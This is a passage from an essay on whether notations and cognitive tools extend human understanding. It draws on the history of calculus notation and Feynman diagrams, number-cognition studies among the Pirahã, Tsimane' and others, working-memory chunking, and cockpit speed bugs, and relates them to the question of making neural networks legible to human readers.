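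Teaching at Cambridge, as well as Newton's dot notation, may explain the poor state of English mathematics around 1800. The university's examination rewarded the geometric methods that students needed for reading Newton, and the university discouraged them from studying much else. The reformers who replaced the dots with Leibniz's d's also imported a textbook of continental methods, so their success can't show what the change of symbols did by itself. National pride is another confounding factor, since Newton and Leibniz had quarrelled over who invented calculus.

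### Feynman diagrams

Physicists adopted Feynman diagrams much faster, and Kaiser's *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams* (2005) shows how. The diagrams addressed a problem in quantum electrodynamics (QED), the theory of how light and charged particles interact. Two electrons repel each other by exchanging photons, and to predict the result, a physicist has to add up a contribution for every way the exchange can happen. Each additional photon multiplies a contribution by about 1/137, so the first few contributions should be enough. But in the mid-1930s one of Werner Heisenberg's students attempted only the first round of corrections and ended up with hundreds of terms, some four or five lines long. The calculations also kept giving infinity as an answer.

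Richard Feynman presented his diagrams at a meeting in Pennsylvania in the spring of 1948. A straight line represents an electron, a wavy line a photon, and a point where they meet the emission or absorption of the photon. Every line and meeting point has a fixed mathematical factor. The physicist draws all the distinct diagrams, multiplies the factors in each one, sums over everywhere the intermediate events could occur, and adds the results. For two electrons there is one diagram with a single photon and nine with two, and having them all on one page makes it harder to forget a term.

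The audience couldn't follow Feynman's talk. Earlier that day Julian Schwinger had held their attention for hours with a different method that used no diagrams. Freeman Dyson, who had talked at length with both men, did the most to spread the diagrams. Within months he proved that the two methods were equivalent, and he published rules for drawing the diagrams and translating them into formulas. In 1949 Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll, whom Dyson had taught, began using the diagrams to calculate how strongly an electron responds to a magnetic field, and obtained 1.001147 in units where the simplest theory gives 1. Kaiser writes that no one had dreamed such calculations possible. Eight years later other physicists found mistakes in the algebra that affected the fifth decimal place. The diagrams had helped Karplus and Kroll list the terms, but the two men still had to work out each one by hand.

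Printed instructions were not enough to spread the method. Dyson trained his young officemates at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and they taught students and colleagues in their next jobs. Between 1949 and 1954, 114 authors used the diagrams in the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. Dyson's officemates and the people they trained submitted more than four-fifths of these articles. Over 80% of the authors were still students or postdocs when they started using the diagrams, while most older physicists never learned to use them. Nobody from the Princeton network worked at the University of Pennsylvania, and one of Dyson's first converts advised a graduate student there to change his dissertation topic or drop out. Soviet physicists began using the diagrams at a comparable rate only after face-to-face workshops with Americans resumed in the mid-1950s.

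The diagrams' uses changed as they spread. Fewer than a fifth of the articles used them for the long QED calculations they suited best. More than half were about nuclear particles, for which the factor is between 7 and 57 instead of 1/137. Each additional exchange then makes the contribution larger, so the first few diagrams don't approximate the answer. In 1951 Feynman warned Enrico Fermi not to believe any such calculation in the theory of mesons, one kind of nuclear particle. Physicists kept drawing the diagrams anyway, often to picture collisions or to keep track of which particles took part in which reactions, and universities developed their own styles.

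### Notations that failed

Most notations disappear. Schlimm reports that Florian Cajori, who published a two-volume history of mathematical symbols in 1928 and 1929, counted about 34 notations for decimal fractions and 35 for partial derivatives. International efforts in 1895, 1903 and 1908 to agree on common symbols failed, and Cajori thought they failed because everyone involved considered their own notation perfect. Many of these notations were rival marks for the same idea, so we can learn little about understanding from their disappearance, and more from the failures of more ambitious systems.

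In 1879 Gottlob Frege published a notation for logic, the *Begriffsschrift*, that used both dimensions of the page. Logicians today write "if A, then if B, then C" as A → (B → C). Frege put the conclusion at the top and the conditions on branches below:

```
├──┬──┬── C
   │  └── B
   └── A
```

A reader who knows that A is true can cut off the lowest branch, leaving "if B, then C". Schlimm considers this step easier to see in Frege's notation than in modern notation, where the main arrow may be anywhere in a long formula. Frege's colleague Ernst Schröder criticised the length of Frege's formulas. But Schlimm argues that they were long because Frege built everything from "not" and "if", and that he could have shortened them by adding a few symbols without changing the layout.

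Hardly anyone except Frege used his notation. It was expensive to print, and it competed with George Boole's notation, which used the familiar + and × from arithmetic. But Frege's treatment of "all" and "some" became a standard part of logic, written in a one-line notation. A notation with real advantages can therefore fall out of use even when the ideas introduced with it are widely adopted.

Leibniz's calculus notation succeeded, but his universal symbolic language did not. From his youth in the 1660s, he hoped for a language in which people could settle disputes by calculating. In a version from 1679, every simple concept gets a prime number and every compound concept gets the product of its parts' numbers. If "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, then "human", meaning rational animal, is 6, and "humans are animals" is true because 6 is divisible by 2. The arithmetic works, but the scheme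 requires a list of the simple concepts, and neither Leibniz nor anyone since has produced one. When he designed his calculus notation, by contrast, he already knew what the symbols had to stand for.

### How much credit the notation deserves

In each successful case, much besides the notation changed, which weakens the case as evidence. Algebraic letters arrived with a new conception of quantity and with printing. According to Heeffer, in *The role of typographical fixity in the acceptance of algebraic symbolism*, printing gave everyone access to problems and their solutions. Arabic numerals spread with banking and commercial schools, and Feynman diagrams spread through a new system of postdoctoral training. A critic of premise 1 can therefore argue that the successes were due mostly to the ideas and the teaching. Heeffer (2008), in *The Emergence of Symbolic Algebra as a Shift in Predominant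 Models*, suggests that earlier historians may have overemphasized new procedures in algebra and paid too little attention to the conceptual changes.

Schlimm has similar doubts. New concepts often come with new notations, so it is easy to retell the history of mathematics as a history of better symbols. Historians also often praise notations for extending to new subjects, but people usually discover these extensions only after adopting a notation, so they can't have been the reason for adopting it. And the Mesopotamians had a place-value system before Roman numerals existed, so it is hard to argue that Europe's use of Roman numerals was all that held mathematics back.

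Schlimm also thinks that the opposite view, that notations merely record ideas people already have, underrates notations. Mathematicians learn about numbers and functions largely by manipulating the expressions for them. Premise 1 requires a case where the ideas stayed the same, the notation changed, and people could then do more. The notation may need to be taught, since a notation that helps only trained people still helps those people.

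Feynman diagrams come closest to this. Dyson's proof means that, in Simon's terms, Feynman's and Schwinger's methods were informationally equivalent for these problems. The two methods were also presented to the same physicists at almost the same time, and the physicists at first preferred Schwinger's. Yet the diagrams soon let graduate students do calculations that had defeated experts. Schwinger later said that the diagrams had "brought computation to the masses", but dismissed them as a matter of "pedagogy, not physics". In saying so he came close to conceding premise 1, which is about what people can work out, not about what is true in physics.

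Even this comparison is confounded, because Dyson's group taught the diagrams energetically and we can't tell from Kaiser's figures how far Schwinger's method would have spread with the same effort. Dyson also used the structure of the diagrams to prove that physicists could remove the infinities from any QED calculation, so the notation soon became part of a new result. The history therefore supports premise 1 for trained people working on particular problems, but experiments would be needed to separate the effect of the notation from the effect of the training.

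### How fast notations spread, and whether understanding came first

| Notation | First available | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic numerals in England | early 1200s | still limited use in 1600 |
| Letters for known and unknown quantities | 1591 | close to modern form in 1637 |
| Leibniz's calculus notation in Britain | 1684 | wide use by 1830 |
| Feynman diagrams in the United States | 1948 | 114 authors in one journal by 1954 |

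The delays were long mainly because it took time for enough people to have both a reason to learn the notations and someone to teach them. Difficulty had little to do with it, since a capable student could learn Leibniz's notation from one textbook. Once a Cambridge examiner used that notation, the change took little more than a decade. By contrast, Danna estimates that Arabic numerals took nearly three centuries to become established in northern Europe after Italian merchants had adopted them. Even the fast cases were slower than they look. In 1953, a Stanford professor still thought it worth mentioning in a letter of recommendation that his student understood Feynman diagrams.

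In most of these cases, someone understood the subject before the notation existed. Al-Khwārizmī solved quadratic equations in words, and Girolamo Cardano published a solution for cubic equations in 1545, almost half a century before Viète's letters. Schwinger removed infinities from QED without diagrams.

A notation that people already have can still lead to further understanding. According to the New Books Network's introduction to an interview with Danna, academics were learning from the merchants' arithmetic by the late sixteenth century, which led to major advances in mathematical theory. The first manuals had appeared about three hundred years earlier.

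Some notations were in use long before they were well understood. Mathematicians used √−1 for centuries without agreeing on what it meant, and in 1846 Augustin-Louis Cauchy still called it a mere calculating tool. They had reason to trust it because they could often check the results. For x³ = 15x + 4, Cardano's method leads through √−121 to the answer 4, and 4³ does equal 15 × 4 + 4. Nuclear physicists had no comparable check on their Feynman diagrams. They drew them for a quarter of a century before a discovery in 1973 led to a sound method for using them to calculate nuclear forces. One physicist compared the habit to the nineteenth-century fashion for measuring skulls, and the Nobel laureate Philip Anderson later asked whether he and his colleagues had been "brainwashed by Feynman".

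## What number words, numerals and the abacus change in people

Nobody can rerun the spread of a notation with everything else held constant, but psychologists can get closer to that experiment with numbers. A few languages have no words for exact quantities, some adults have never learned to count very far, and experimenters can briefly stop fluent counters from using their number words. In most of the studies, the experimenter puts out some objects, and the participant has to put out the same number of other objects without speaking or writing.

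### How to tell an estimate from a count

Adults, infants and many animals can keep track of up to three or four objects exactly. For larger sets they rely on the approximate number sense, which produces an estimate without counting. These estimates follow Weber's law: the error grows in proportion to the quantity. If someone's typical error (the standard deviation of their answers) is 15% of the true number, it is 0.6 for 4 objects and 1.8 for 12. If the errors also follow a bell curve, the person is exactly right about 60% of the time for 4 objects and about 22% of the time for 12. Comparisons also depend on ratios, so telling 24 dots from 20 is about as hard as telling 48 from 40.

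People who count make a different pattern of mistakes. Suppose a hurried counter has a 5% chance of skipping each object. A large set gives more opportunities to skip, but the typical error grows more slowly than the set does. Frank, Fedorenko and colleagues (2012), in *Verbal interference suppresses exact numerical representation*, also describe people who use an exact trick, such as pairing objects up by eye, and fall back on estimating when they lose track. They lose track more often with more objects, so their error grows faster than the set. Here are some made-up but typical numbers:

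| Method | Typical error, 4 objects | Typical error, 12 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating | 0.60 (15%) | 1.80 (15%) |
| Counting, with a 5% chance of skipping each object | 0.44 (11%) | 0.75 (6%) |
| Pairing by eye, with a 5% chance per object of losing track and then estimating | 0.26 (6%) | 1.22 (10%) |

Two groups can get similar scores by different methods, and the trend in the percentages helps to tell the methods apart. But establishing a trend takes many trials, and most of these studies had few participants.

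### Adults without exact number words

The Pirahã are hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon. *Numerical Cognition Without Words* (Gordon, 2004) describes their counting system as "one-two-many" and reports tests of seven people, though four men supplied most of the data. Gordon laid out batteries or nuts on one side of a stick, and the participant tried to match the number with batteries on the other side. Even when both sides were plain rows, participants got only about 75% of the larger sets right. In several harder versions, accuracy fell to zero for the largest sets.

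On average, the answers were close to the true number. For sets of more than three objects, the typical error stayed at about 15% of the set size, roughly the same as when college students estimate. Gordon concluded that people who have never encountered a number system can't represent even four or five objects exactly, and called this a rare case of language determining what people can think.

Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a cognitive technology*, tested the Pirahã again with a larger sample and steadier objects. To check the vocabulary, they first asked people to describe a growing or shrinking pile of spools of thread. When the pile grew from one spool to ten, all six speakers used the word *hói* for a single spool. When it shrank from ten to one, other speakers used *hói* for as many as six. The word therefore probably means something like "few" or "fewer", and the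 Pirahã seem to have no word even for exactly one.

Fourteen adults, most of the adult population of one village, then matched spools with balloons. They were almost perfect when the spools formed a row parallel to their own, even if the gaps between spools were uneven. They were right less than half the time when the row pointed away from them, when the experimenter hid it, or when the experimenter dropped the spools into a cup one at a time. Their errors in these harder tasks again followed the pattern expected from estimating. Frank and colleagues suspect that Gordon's participants did worse with parallel rows because the batteries he used could roll on the uneven surface.

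The Pirahã seem to have trouble transferring an exact quantity from one place to another, and remembering a quantity is only one case of this. When the two rows were parallel, participants could put one balloon next to each spool without knowing how many there were. They got only 24 of 56 trials right when the row of spools pointed away from them, even though the spools stayed in view. In those trials they needed some way to carry the quantity over to their own row, such as keeping a finger on each spool in turn or using a number word.

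The Mundurukú, another Amazonian people, have number words up to five but use most of them loosely. In *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group*, Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004) used a laptop to test 55 Mundurukú speakers, including children, and ten French speakers. The Mundurukú used their word for five on only 28% of trials with five dots, and also used it for six to nine dots. When asked which of two clouds of 20 to 80 dots had more dots, they were almost as precise as the French. They did just as well as the French at judging whether two sets of dots that disappeared into a can added up to more than a third set.

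The Mundurukú had more trouble with exact subtraction. Participants saw some dots go into a can and some come out, then pointed to a picture of what was left, which was always zero, one or two dots. The Mundurukú were close to perfect when the can started with fewer than four dots. When it started with eight, they were right about half the time, while guessing would be right a third of the time. The French found nearly all of these problems easy. Since the Mundurukú have a word for five but don't use it to mean exactly five, Pica and colleagues suggest that the names matter less than a counting routine, in which people pair each object with the next word in a fixed list.

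### Fluent counters who can't use their number words

The Pirahã differ from the French or American controls in much more than vocabulary. They don't use money or units of measurement and don't keep track of ages, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Counting Ability May Emerge From the “Cognitive Technology” of Number Words* points out. They may simply have little practice with exact quantities or interest in them.

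One way around this problem is to take the number words away from people who have them. In the 2012 study, Frank and colleagues gave the Pirahã tasks to 35 English speakers in the Boston area, who had to repeat radio news aloud as they heard it over headphones. People who can count freely find these tasks trivial. These are the shares of correct answers in both groups, although the English speakers had to match somewhat larger sets, of up to 12 spools:

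| Arrangement of the spools | Pirahã | English speakers repeating the news |
|---|---|---|
| Row parallel to the participant's | 96% | 91% |
| Parallel row with uneven gaps | 89% | 97% |
| Row pointing away | 43% | 86% |
| Row, then hidden | 43% | 84% |
| Dropped into a cup one at a time | 33% | 54% |

With the cup, the English speakers' typical error stayed at about 14% of the set size, so they were estimating too. When the row pointed away or disappeared, they did much better than the Pirahã, and their relative error rose with the size of the set. Some said afterwards that they had split the row into small groups or lined objects up in their heads. A lifetime of dealing with exact numbers may have taught them to look for such tricks, or people from a selective university may just be better at inventing them.

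Two further experiments narrowed down the cause. In one, 15 people did the cup task and repeated the news during only part of it. They were right 87% of the time when they talked only while laying out the balloons, but 66% when they talked only while the spools were going into the cup. Number words therefore help most when people are taking in the quantity.

The other experiment tested whether any distraction would have the same effect. Twenty-four students watched dots appear one after another while remembering either a string of consonants or a set of positions on a grid. Frank and colleagues adjusted the length of each memory task for each student until both interfered equally with an unrelated visual search. Students reproduced the number of dots correctly 72% of the time while remembering consonants and 86% of the time while remembering positions. As the number of dots grew, their relative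 error stayed flat with the consonants, which indicates estimating, and fell with the positions, which indicates counting. The main analysis left out almost half of the trials because students made mistakes in the memory task, but including those trials gave the same pattern.

This is fairly direct evidence for premise 1, because the same people did the same task with and without the use of their symbols. But they had all grown up with numbers, so temporarily blocking their number words can't show what they could think if they had never learned any.

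### People who use money but have no counting words

In *Number without a language model* (2011), Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues studied four deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never had access to a conventional language, spoken or signed. They communicate through gestures of their own, called homesigns. Unlike the Pirahã, these homesigners live in a society that uses exact numbers all the time. They hold jobs and recognize coins and notes, and three of the four did better than chance on every test with money, such as judging whether nine 10-unit coins are worth more than a 100-unit note.

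The homesigners also use their fingers to communicate numbers, but not accurately. One held up nine fingers when retelling a short animation with ten sheep. In matching tasks with more than three items, the homesigners were right 33% of the time. Four hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school were right 91% of the time, and two deaf users of American Sign Language were right 94% of the time, so neither deafness nor a lack of schooling explains the difference.

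In the most informative test, the experimenter put some objects in a box, held up the right number of fingers, and then changed the contents or only stirred them. When the number stayed the same, the homesigners repeated the original gesture on 97% of trials. When the experimenter removed one object or doubled the number, they never repeated it, and they nearly always adjusted their fingers in the right direction. They evidently understood that a set has an exact size and that removing a single object changes it, but they had no reliable way to determine that size.

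They did have part of a method. When they could see the objects, they often raised one finger for each, then used the fingers to decide how many objects to put out. But they didn't do this when the experimenter knocked on their fist a number of times, although fingers would have been especially useful there. They also didn't put one disk next to each of the experimenter's disks, which had worked well for the Pirahã. Spaepen and colleagues conclude that living among people who count is not enough for someone to invent counting.

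But the homesigners lacked a whole language, not just number words, so some of their trouble with larger sets could come from missing something more general than a counting list. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities*, a 2025 study of deaf and hard-of-hearing children, reports that late exposure to language causes difficulties even with small quantities. The homesigners don't fit this pattern neatly, because they handled one to three objects well.

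### One population with different counting ranges

In *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022) studied 30 adults from one people, the Tsimane' of Bolivia, to avoid comparing cultures. The Tsimane' language has a regular base-ten system that can express large numbers, but not everyone has learned all of it. Half the participants could count only to somewhere between 6 and 20, and the other half could count past 40.

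Participants matched a row of pebbles by making their own row, either parallel to it or at a right angle. The experimenters added pebbles after correct answers and took some away after mistakes. When the rows were at a right angle, people who could count only to low numbers started to lose accuracy between 7 and 11 pebbles, and people who could count higher did so after 28, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Pitt and colleagues used each person's answers to calculate the point at which that person switched from exact matching to estimating. This point was at or below the highest number the person could count to.

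They call this unambiguous evidence that language enables large exact number concepts. That is a little too strong, because nobody assigned the participants to learn more or fewer number words. Adults who count further may also trade more, and so get more practice with quantities. da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*, cite a finding that more than half of Tsimane' adults could count without any schooling, and taking part in a market economy may be enough to learn how. Still, differences in practice would not obviously make people switch to estimating near the end of their own counting list, so where they switch is good evidence that the list itself matters.

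Pitt, Schneider and colleagues found in *Procedures and principles of number* that some Tsimane' people who had fully mastered counting still failed tests of the principles behind it. How high people could count predicted their success on these tests better than age or schooling did.

The 2026 study tested 12 speakers of Awetý, a Brazilian language that earlier descriptions listed as having five or ten number terms. It has exactly twenty, built on hands and feet. The phrase for six means roughly that the count has crossed over to the other hand, and the phrase for twenty means "our feet are complete". The speakers matched sets of up to 20 blocks with about 95% accuracy or better, close to the Brazilian Portuguese speakers in the study. They were right 87.5% of the time when they had to lay out blocks to match a series of knocks heard in random order. These results fit the Tsimane' findings,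 but nobody has yet tested whether the speakers start estimating at 21. Many of them also know other languages with number words, which would complicate that test.

### Calculating on an imagined abacus

People can keep track of exact quantities with tools other than number words. Frank and colleagues argue that this takes a routine for going through the objects and something that stands for the result. Counting aloud provides both, since the last word a person says stands for the whole set. Knots and tally marks can do the same. Edward Gibson, who worked on both the Pirahã and the Tsimane' studies, said that people could use their fingers (Medical Xpress, 2022). Emma Young, a writer for the British Psychological Society, gives the example of an abacus, on which patterns of counters represent very large numbers without words.

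On a Japanese abacus, each column represents one digit. The bead above a bar is worth five and the four beads below it are worth one each, and a bead counts when the user has pushed it against the bar. This is 728, showing only the beads that count:

```
              7      2      8
fives         ●             ●
bar         ───────────────────
ones          ●●     ●●     ●●●
```

To add 8 to 7, the user can treat 8 as 10 − 2, pushing one bead to the bar in the tens column and moving two beads away from the bar in the ones column. This leaves a ten and a five. With enough practice, some people no longer need the device and instead move the beads of an imagined abacus, a technique known as mental abacus.

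The number 728 takes nine beads, which would be a lot to keep in mind separately. Michael Frank and David Barner studied children in India who had learned the technique, and concluded in 2011 that they store each column as a single visual unit with its own internal pattern, so the nine beads become three units. The children could handle about three or four columns this way before their accuracy suffered. Talking while they calculated, the kind of interference that stops ordinary counting, disturbed them relatively little, though it clearly disturbed people without the training.

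Barner and colleagues published a randomised trial of mental abacus training in 2016. It followed 204 children at a school in India for three years, starting when they were between five and seven. One group learned mental abacus, and the other spent the same additional hours on the standard mathematics curriculum. By the end, the abacus group did better at arithmetic than the other group. But the training did not improve general abilities such as working memory, the capacity to hold and use information for a few seconds. Children who started with better spatial working memory benefited more from the abacus training.

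This trial tests premise 1 in a way that the studies of number words can't. Both groups of schoolchildren had symbols for exact numbers, which the Pirahã lack, and both spent equal time learning. The abacus group only imagined the abacus, so its advantage can't have come from having a device in hand. But the abacus lessons may have included more calculation practice than the ordinary ones, which would explain part of the advantage.

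A later trial by Barner and colleagues, reported in 2017, found less benefit from a year of mental abacus lessons in first- and second-grade classes in the United States. The first-graders struggled to learn the technique. The second-graders had more success, but neither grade calculated significantly better than classes with the standard curriculum, and the second-graders showed only hints of an advantage in understanding place value. The two trials also differed in country and school, so the earlier trial's two extra years of lessons may not explain its better results. In both trials, learning the abacus left general cognitive abilities unchanged.

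### New concepts or a technology for old ones

These findings have two common readings. In the first, symbols give people concepts they did not have before. Gordon's version is the strongest, holding that people without number words lack the idea of an exact quantity. In the second, number words are a "cognitive technology" for storing and handling quantities that people can already grasp. *Language as a Cognitive Technology* (Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson, 2008) claims that languages leave the underlying representations unchanged and provide abstractions that make information easier to store and process.

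Gordon's version predicts that people without number words should fail any task that requires an exact match, even with two parallel rows. The Pirahã in the second study got 54 of 56 such trials right. The homesigners' performance with the box also counts against it, since they knew that one object more or less makes a difference. The technology reading predicts both results. It also predicts that fluent counters should go back to estimating when they can't use their number words, and that a system without words should work too. The cup experiment and the mental abacus support these predictions.

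A study of indigenous Australian children seems to challenge even the technology reading. The children spoke Warlpiri or Anindilyakwa, which have no words for high exact numbers in common use, and did as well on exact number tasks as English-speaking children from Melbourne. According to *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* (2022), they used spatial strategies, while the Melbourne children mostly used language. But Frank and colleagues point out that the English-speaking children got fewer than half of the problems like 3 + 1 right. A comparison with children who hardly use their number words can't show that number words are unimportant.

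Some results fit the technology reading less well. Tsimane' adults with a short counting range were only 70% accurate with more than five pebbles, even when the rows were parallel, and the homesigners never thought of putting one disk next to another. If everyone already understands exact matching, it is odd that these people didn't use it. They may have understood that sets have exact sizes without realizing that two sets are equal in size if their items pair off.

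The evidence against Gordon doesn't rule out a more moderate version of the first reading. People may understand without words that every set has an exact size, yet need a symbol to think of a particular size, such as exactly nine. Frank and colleagues accept something close to this. They describe number words as a tool for creating mental representations of exact set sizes, and they don't think their experiments show that the Pirahã had such representations for large sets. Someone can match two rows without them, just by putting one balloon next to each spool. By 2012 they held that number words let people "attain genuinely new numerical abilities" while the old ones remain. The two sides now disagree mostly about what to call a concept.

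Researchers also disagree about where number concepts come from. Spelke (2017), in *Core Knowledge, Language, and Number*, contrasts Gallistel and Gelman, who regard the natural numbers as a product of evolution, with Carey, who holds that learning to count helps children construct them. Premise 1 doesn't depend on who is right, since on either view people with a counting system can answer questions they could otherwise only guess at. But the dispute affects how much to expect from a new notation. If symbols only store and organize what people can already grasp, a notation for neural networks can help readers only with ideas that someone could also explain without it, slowly and in small cases. If symbols can also make new concepts available, nobody can judge from today's descriptions of networks what a trained reader might eventually understand.

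## In what sense human capacity is fixed

"Human capacity" can mean the capacity of an unaided brain, of a trained person, or of a trained person working with notation, instruments and colleagues. The brain has presumably changed very little since people began to write, but a fixed limit on the unaided brain doesn't imply the same limit for a trained person or a well-equipped team. Someone who accepts that number words and the abacus help people calculate can still argue that human capacity has a ceiling, that notation can't raise it by much, and that large networks lie above it. That argument assumes that the brain's fixed limit also applies to trained people and teams.

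### The unaided brain

Psychologists often measure the brain's capacity by how much people can hold in working memory. In 1956 George Miller suggested about seven items, such as the digits 9 1 7 0 3 1 2. Nelson Cowan later proposed about four chunks, where a chunk is a group of items that a person has learned through practice to treat as one. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example 911 007 101 123, which is twelve digits but only four chunks for someone who already knows each group.

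*Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* gives Cowan's figure as four plus or minus one, which applies when people get little help from grouping or long-term memory. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment in which Chen and Cowan kept people from silently repeating words. They then recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a well-learned pair of words.

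The limit also varies with the material. People can recall around eight digits and almost six concrete words, but only four or five colours and one or two shaded cubes. Researchers still disagree about how to define and measure the limit, as *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* explains. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) argues that the limit applies to temporary links between items, not to the items themselves. As his word lists got longer, participants still remembered which words they had seen, and very rarely chose one that wasn't on the list, but they increasingly confused the listed words with one another.

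If Oberauer is right, the limit is a particular problem for anyone reading a neural network, who needs to know which parts act on which. The number of possible pairs rises from 6 with four parts to 66 with twelve.

Practice doesn't seem to raise the limit. *Can short-term memory be trained?* (Norris, Hall and Gathercole, 2019) reviews earlier attempts to train memory for digits. Some produced large gains, but only when people found a way to recode the digits. In one study, participants learned to turn digits into finger movements and could then remember up to 50% more digits. The paper reports little evidence that the underlying capacity had changed. The capacity of the unaided brain is therefore the best candidate for something fixed, but a limit on the number of chunks does not determine how much each chunk can contain.

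### How training enlarges a chunk

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters consider about as many moves as weaker players do. But masters could rebuild an unfamiliar position almost perfectly after seeing it for five seconds, and weaker players could not. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated the test with a master, a good club player and a beginner, using positions from real games with 24 to 26 pieces in the middle game and 12 to 15 near the end.

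| After looking for five seconds | Master | Club player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces placed correctly, middle game | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Pieces placed correctly, near the end | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Pieces in the first chunk, middle game | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Chunks recalled, middle game | 7.7 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

To find the chunks, Chase and Simon timed the pauses between placements and assumed that a pause of more than two seconds marked the start of a new chunk. They tested this assumption by having the players copy positions that stayed in view. The pieces a player placed after a single glance were related in much the same ways as those placed in quick succession from memory. In both cases, the pieces often defended each other, stood on neighbouring squares or had the same colour. More than three-quarters of the master's chunks were of three familiar kinds, such as a chain of pawns or a king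 sheltered behind its pawns.

When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master lost his advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. The master evidently didn't have a better memory in general. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) found that experts usually keep a modest advantage even with random material. Across 28 samples from chess, music, programming and other fields, the correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for unpublished studies. Sala and Gobet's explanation is that a few familiar patterns turn up by chance in any random arrangement, and experts know more patterns.

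Chase and Simon's theory predicted that the master would recall larger chunks but no more of them, yet he did recall more. This may be because it is hard to pick up more than four or five chess pieces at once, so his larger chunks may have been counted as several. In *Chunks in expert memory*, Gobet and Clarkson tested twelve players with both a physical board and a computer display. On the computer, masters placed chunks of up to 15 pieces, and in most cases players recalled no more than three chunks. Gobet and Clarkson suggest that even Cowan's estimate of four may be too high. Their results suggest that the brain's limit is tighter, and the effect of training larger, than Chase and Simon thought.

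A person can also build chunks deliberately. *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span* (Chase and Ericsson, 1979) describes a man, SF, who listened to random digits at one per second and tried to repeat them in order. He started at 7 digits and reached 70 after about 200 hours of practice over 18 months. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) later reported 79 digits.

SF, a good long-distance runner, remembered digits as running times. He turned 3492 into 3:49.2, close to the world record for the mile. When digits didn't work as a time, he used ages or dates, so 893 became 89.3, the age of a very old man, and 1946 became the year after the Second World War. But seven groups of four digits make only 28 digits, so this code alone can't explain a span of 70. SF also decided in advance how to arrange the groups into larger groups, and those into still larger ones. When the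 experimenters read him one group and asked for the one before or after it, he took 4.4 seconds on average if both belonged to the same larger group and 10 seconds if they didn't.

Another trainee invented an elaborate code of dates and times of day, but no such hierarchy, and got stuck at about 18 digits. The experimenters taught SF's whole system to a second runner, who was ahead of SF's pace after about 75 hours. So one person's way of organizing material can help another, at least if they share the knowledge it draws on.

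After SF had practiced for three months, the experimenters gave him consonants instead of digits, and his span fell back to about six. Even with digits, each of his codes almost always covered two to four digits and never more than five, and he rarely combined more than four groups at any level of the hierarchy. Chase and Ericsson conclude that his short-term memory had not grown, even though training increased his digit span tenfold. His span for consonants did not improve at all.

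Chunking can therefore help with a network only if the same patterns recur, and it helps more if most interactions occur within those patterns. Suppose the twelve parts, with their 66 possible pairs, fall into three groups of four, and parts in different groups affect each other only through their group's total output. A reader can then study the 6 pairs within each group, one group at a time, followed by the 3 pairs of groups. If every part interacts with every other in a way that no grouping can separate, practice will not produce useful chunks. Whether real networks can be grouped this way depends on the networks (premise 2), not on the brain.

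### A cockpit that remembers

Even a trained person works with more than a brain. Hutchins, in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, examines how airline pilots handle a set of numbers that they must not get wrong. The wings of an airliner suit fast flight, so the crew has to extend panels called slats and flaps as the plane slows down to land. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the plane's weight. Extending the panels much too early puts a heavy load on them, and extending them too late can make the plane lose lift and drop. In the MD-80, a mid-sized jet, the crew proceeds like this:

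1. About half an hour before landing, one pilot reads the plane's weight from a display, for example 121,600 pounds.
2. The pilot opens a booklet of printed cards at the one for 122,000 pounds and puts it where both pilots can see it. It lists the speed for every setting, such as 227 knots with nothing extended.
3. Each pilot slides four markers, called speed bugs, around the edge of an airspeed dial to 227, 177, 152 and 128 knots. The last is a landing speed.
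4. As the plane slows, the needle moves towards a bug, and the pilot who is flying calls for the next setting.

By step 4 the pilots don't have to remember the speeds or even read the numbers on the dial. They only have to see how close the needle is to a bug and know which setting the bug stands for. Without the bugs, they would have to remember four speeds and the setting that goes with each during one of the busiest parts of the flight, which would strain working memory.

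Pilots have also found an unplanned use for the bugs. On final approach, one pilot has to announce when the speed is more than five knots off target. A separate orange bug marks the target and happens to be about ten knots wide. If the needle points to any part of it, the speed is close enough, and the pilot doesn't need to subtract.

Hutchins argues that the cockpit as a whole, including the pilots, cards and dials, remembers the speeds. He objects to the usual description of speed bugs as a memory aid because the pilots' own memories work no better than before. His evidence is an airline's manual and more than 100 flights as an observer. He didn't compare crews with and without bugs, so he can't say how many errors the bugs prevent. *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)* argues that his account still falls short of describing the cockpit as a joint system. Neither limitation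 casts doubt on his main observation, that the bugs let pilots look instead of having to remember and compare numbers.

*Partners in Cognition*, by Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, distinguishes effects *with* a technology, which occur while people are using it, from effects *of* a technology, which remain when they work without it. The speed bugs mainly have effects *with*, since pilots without them have to remember the numbers again. An abacus can have both kinds of effect, because some people who have trained on one can later calculate on an imagined abacus. Salomon and colleagues argue that both kinds depend on the user's mindful engagement.

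Premise 1 requires only effects with a notation, meaning gains people show while using it. If an auditor can answer questions about a network quickly and accurately using a diagram, the network is legible to that auditor with that diagram, even if the auditor could answer nothing without it. Similarly, a physicist can understand a calculation that she needs paper to do.

A person with notation, instruments and colleagues therefore has no fixed capacity in any useful sense, because people keep adding to these aids. The aids still have to work within the brain's small capacity. A wall chart can show all 66 pairs of twelve parts, but a reader can take in only a few at a time, so the chart helps if the reader can answer the question in small steps, as the pilots do.

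### Whether the notebook is part of the mind

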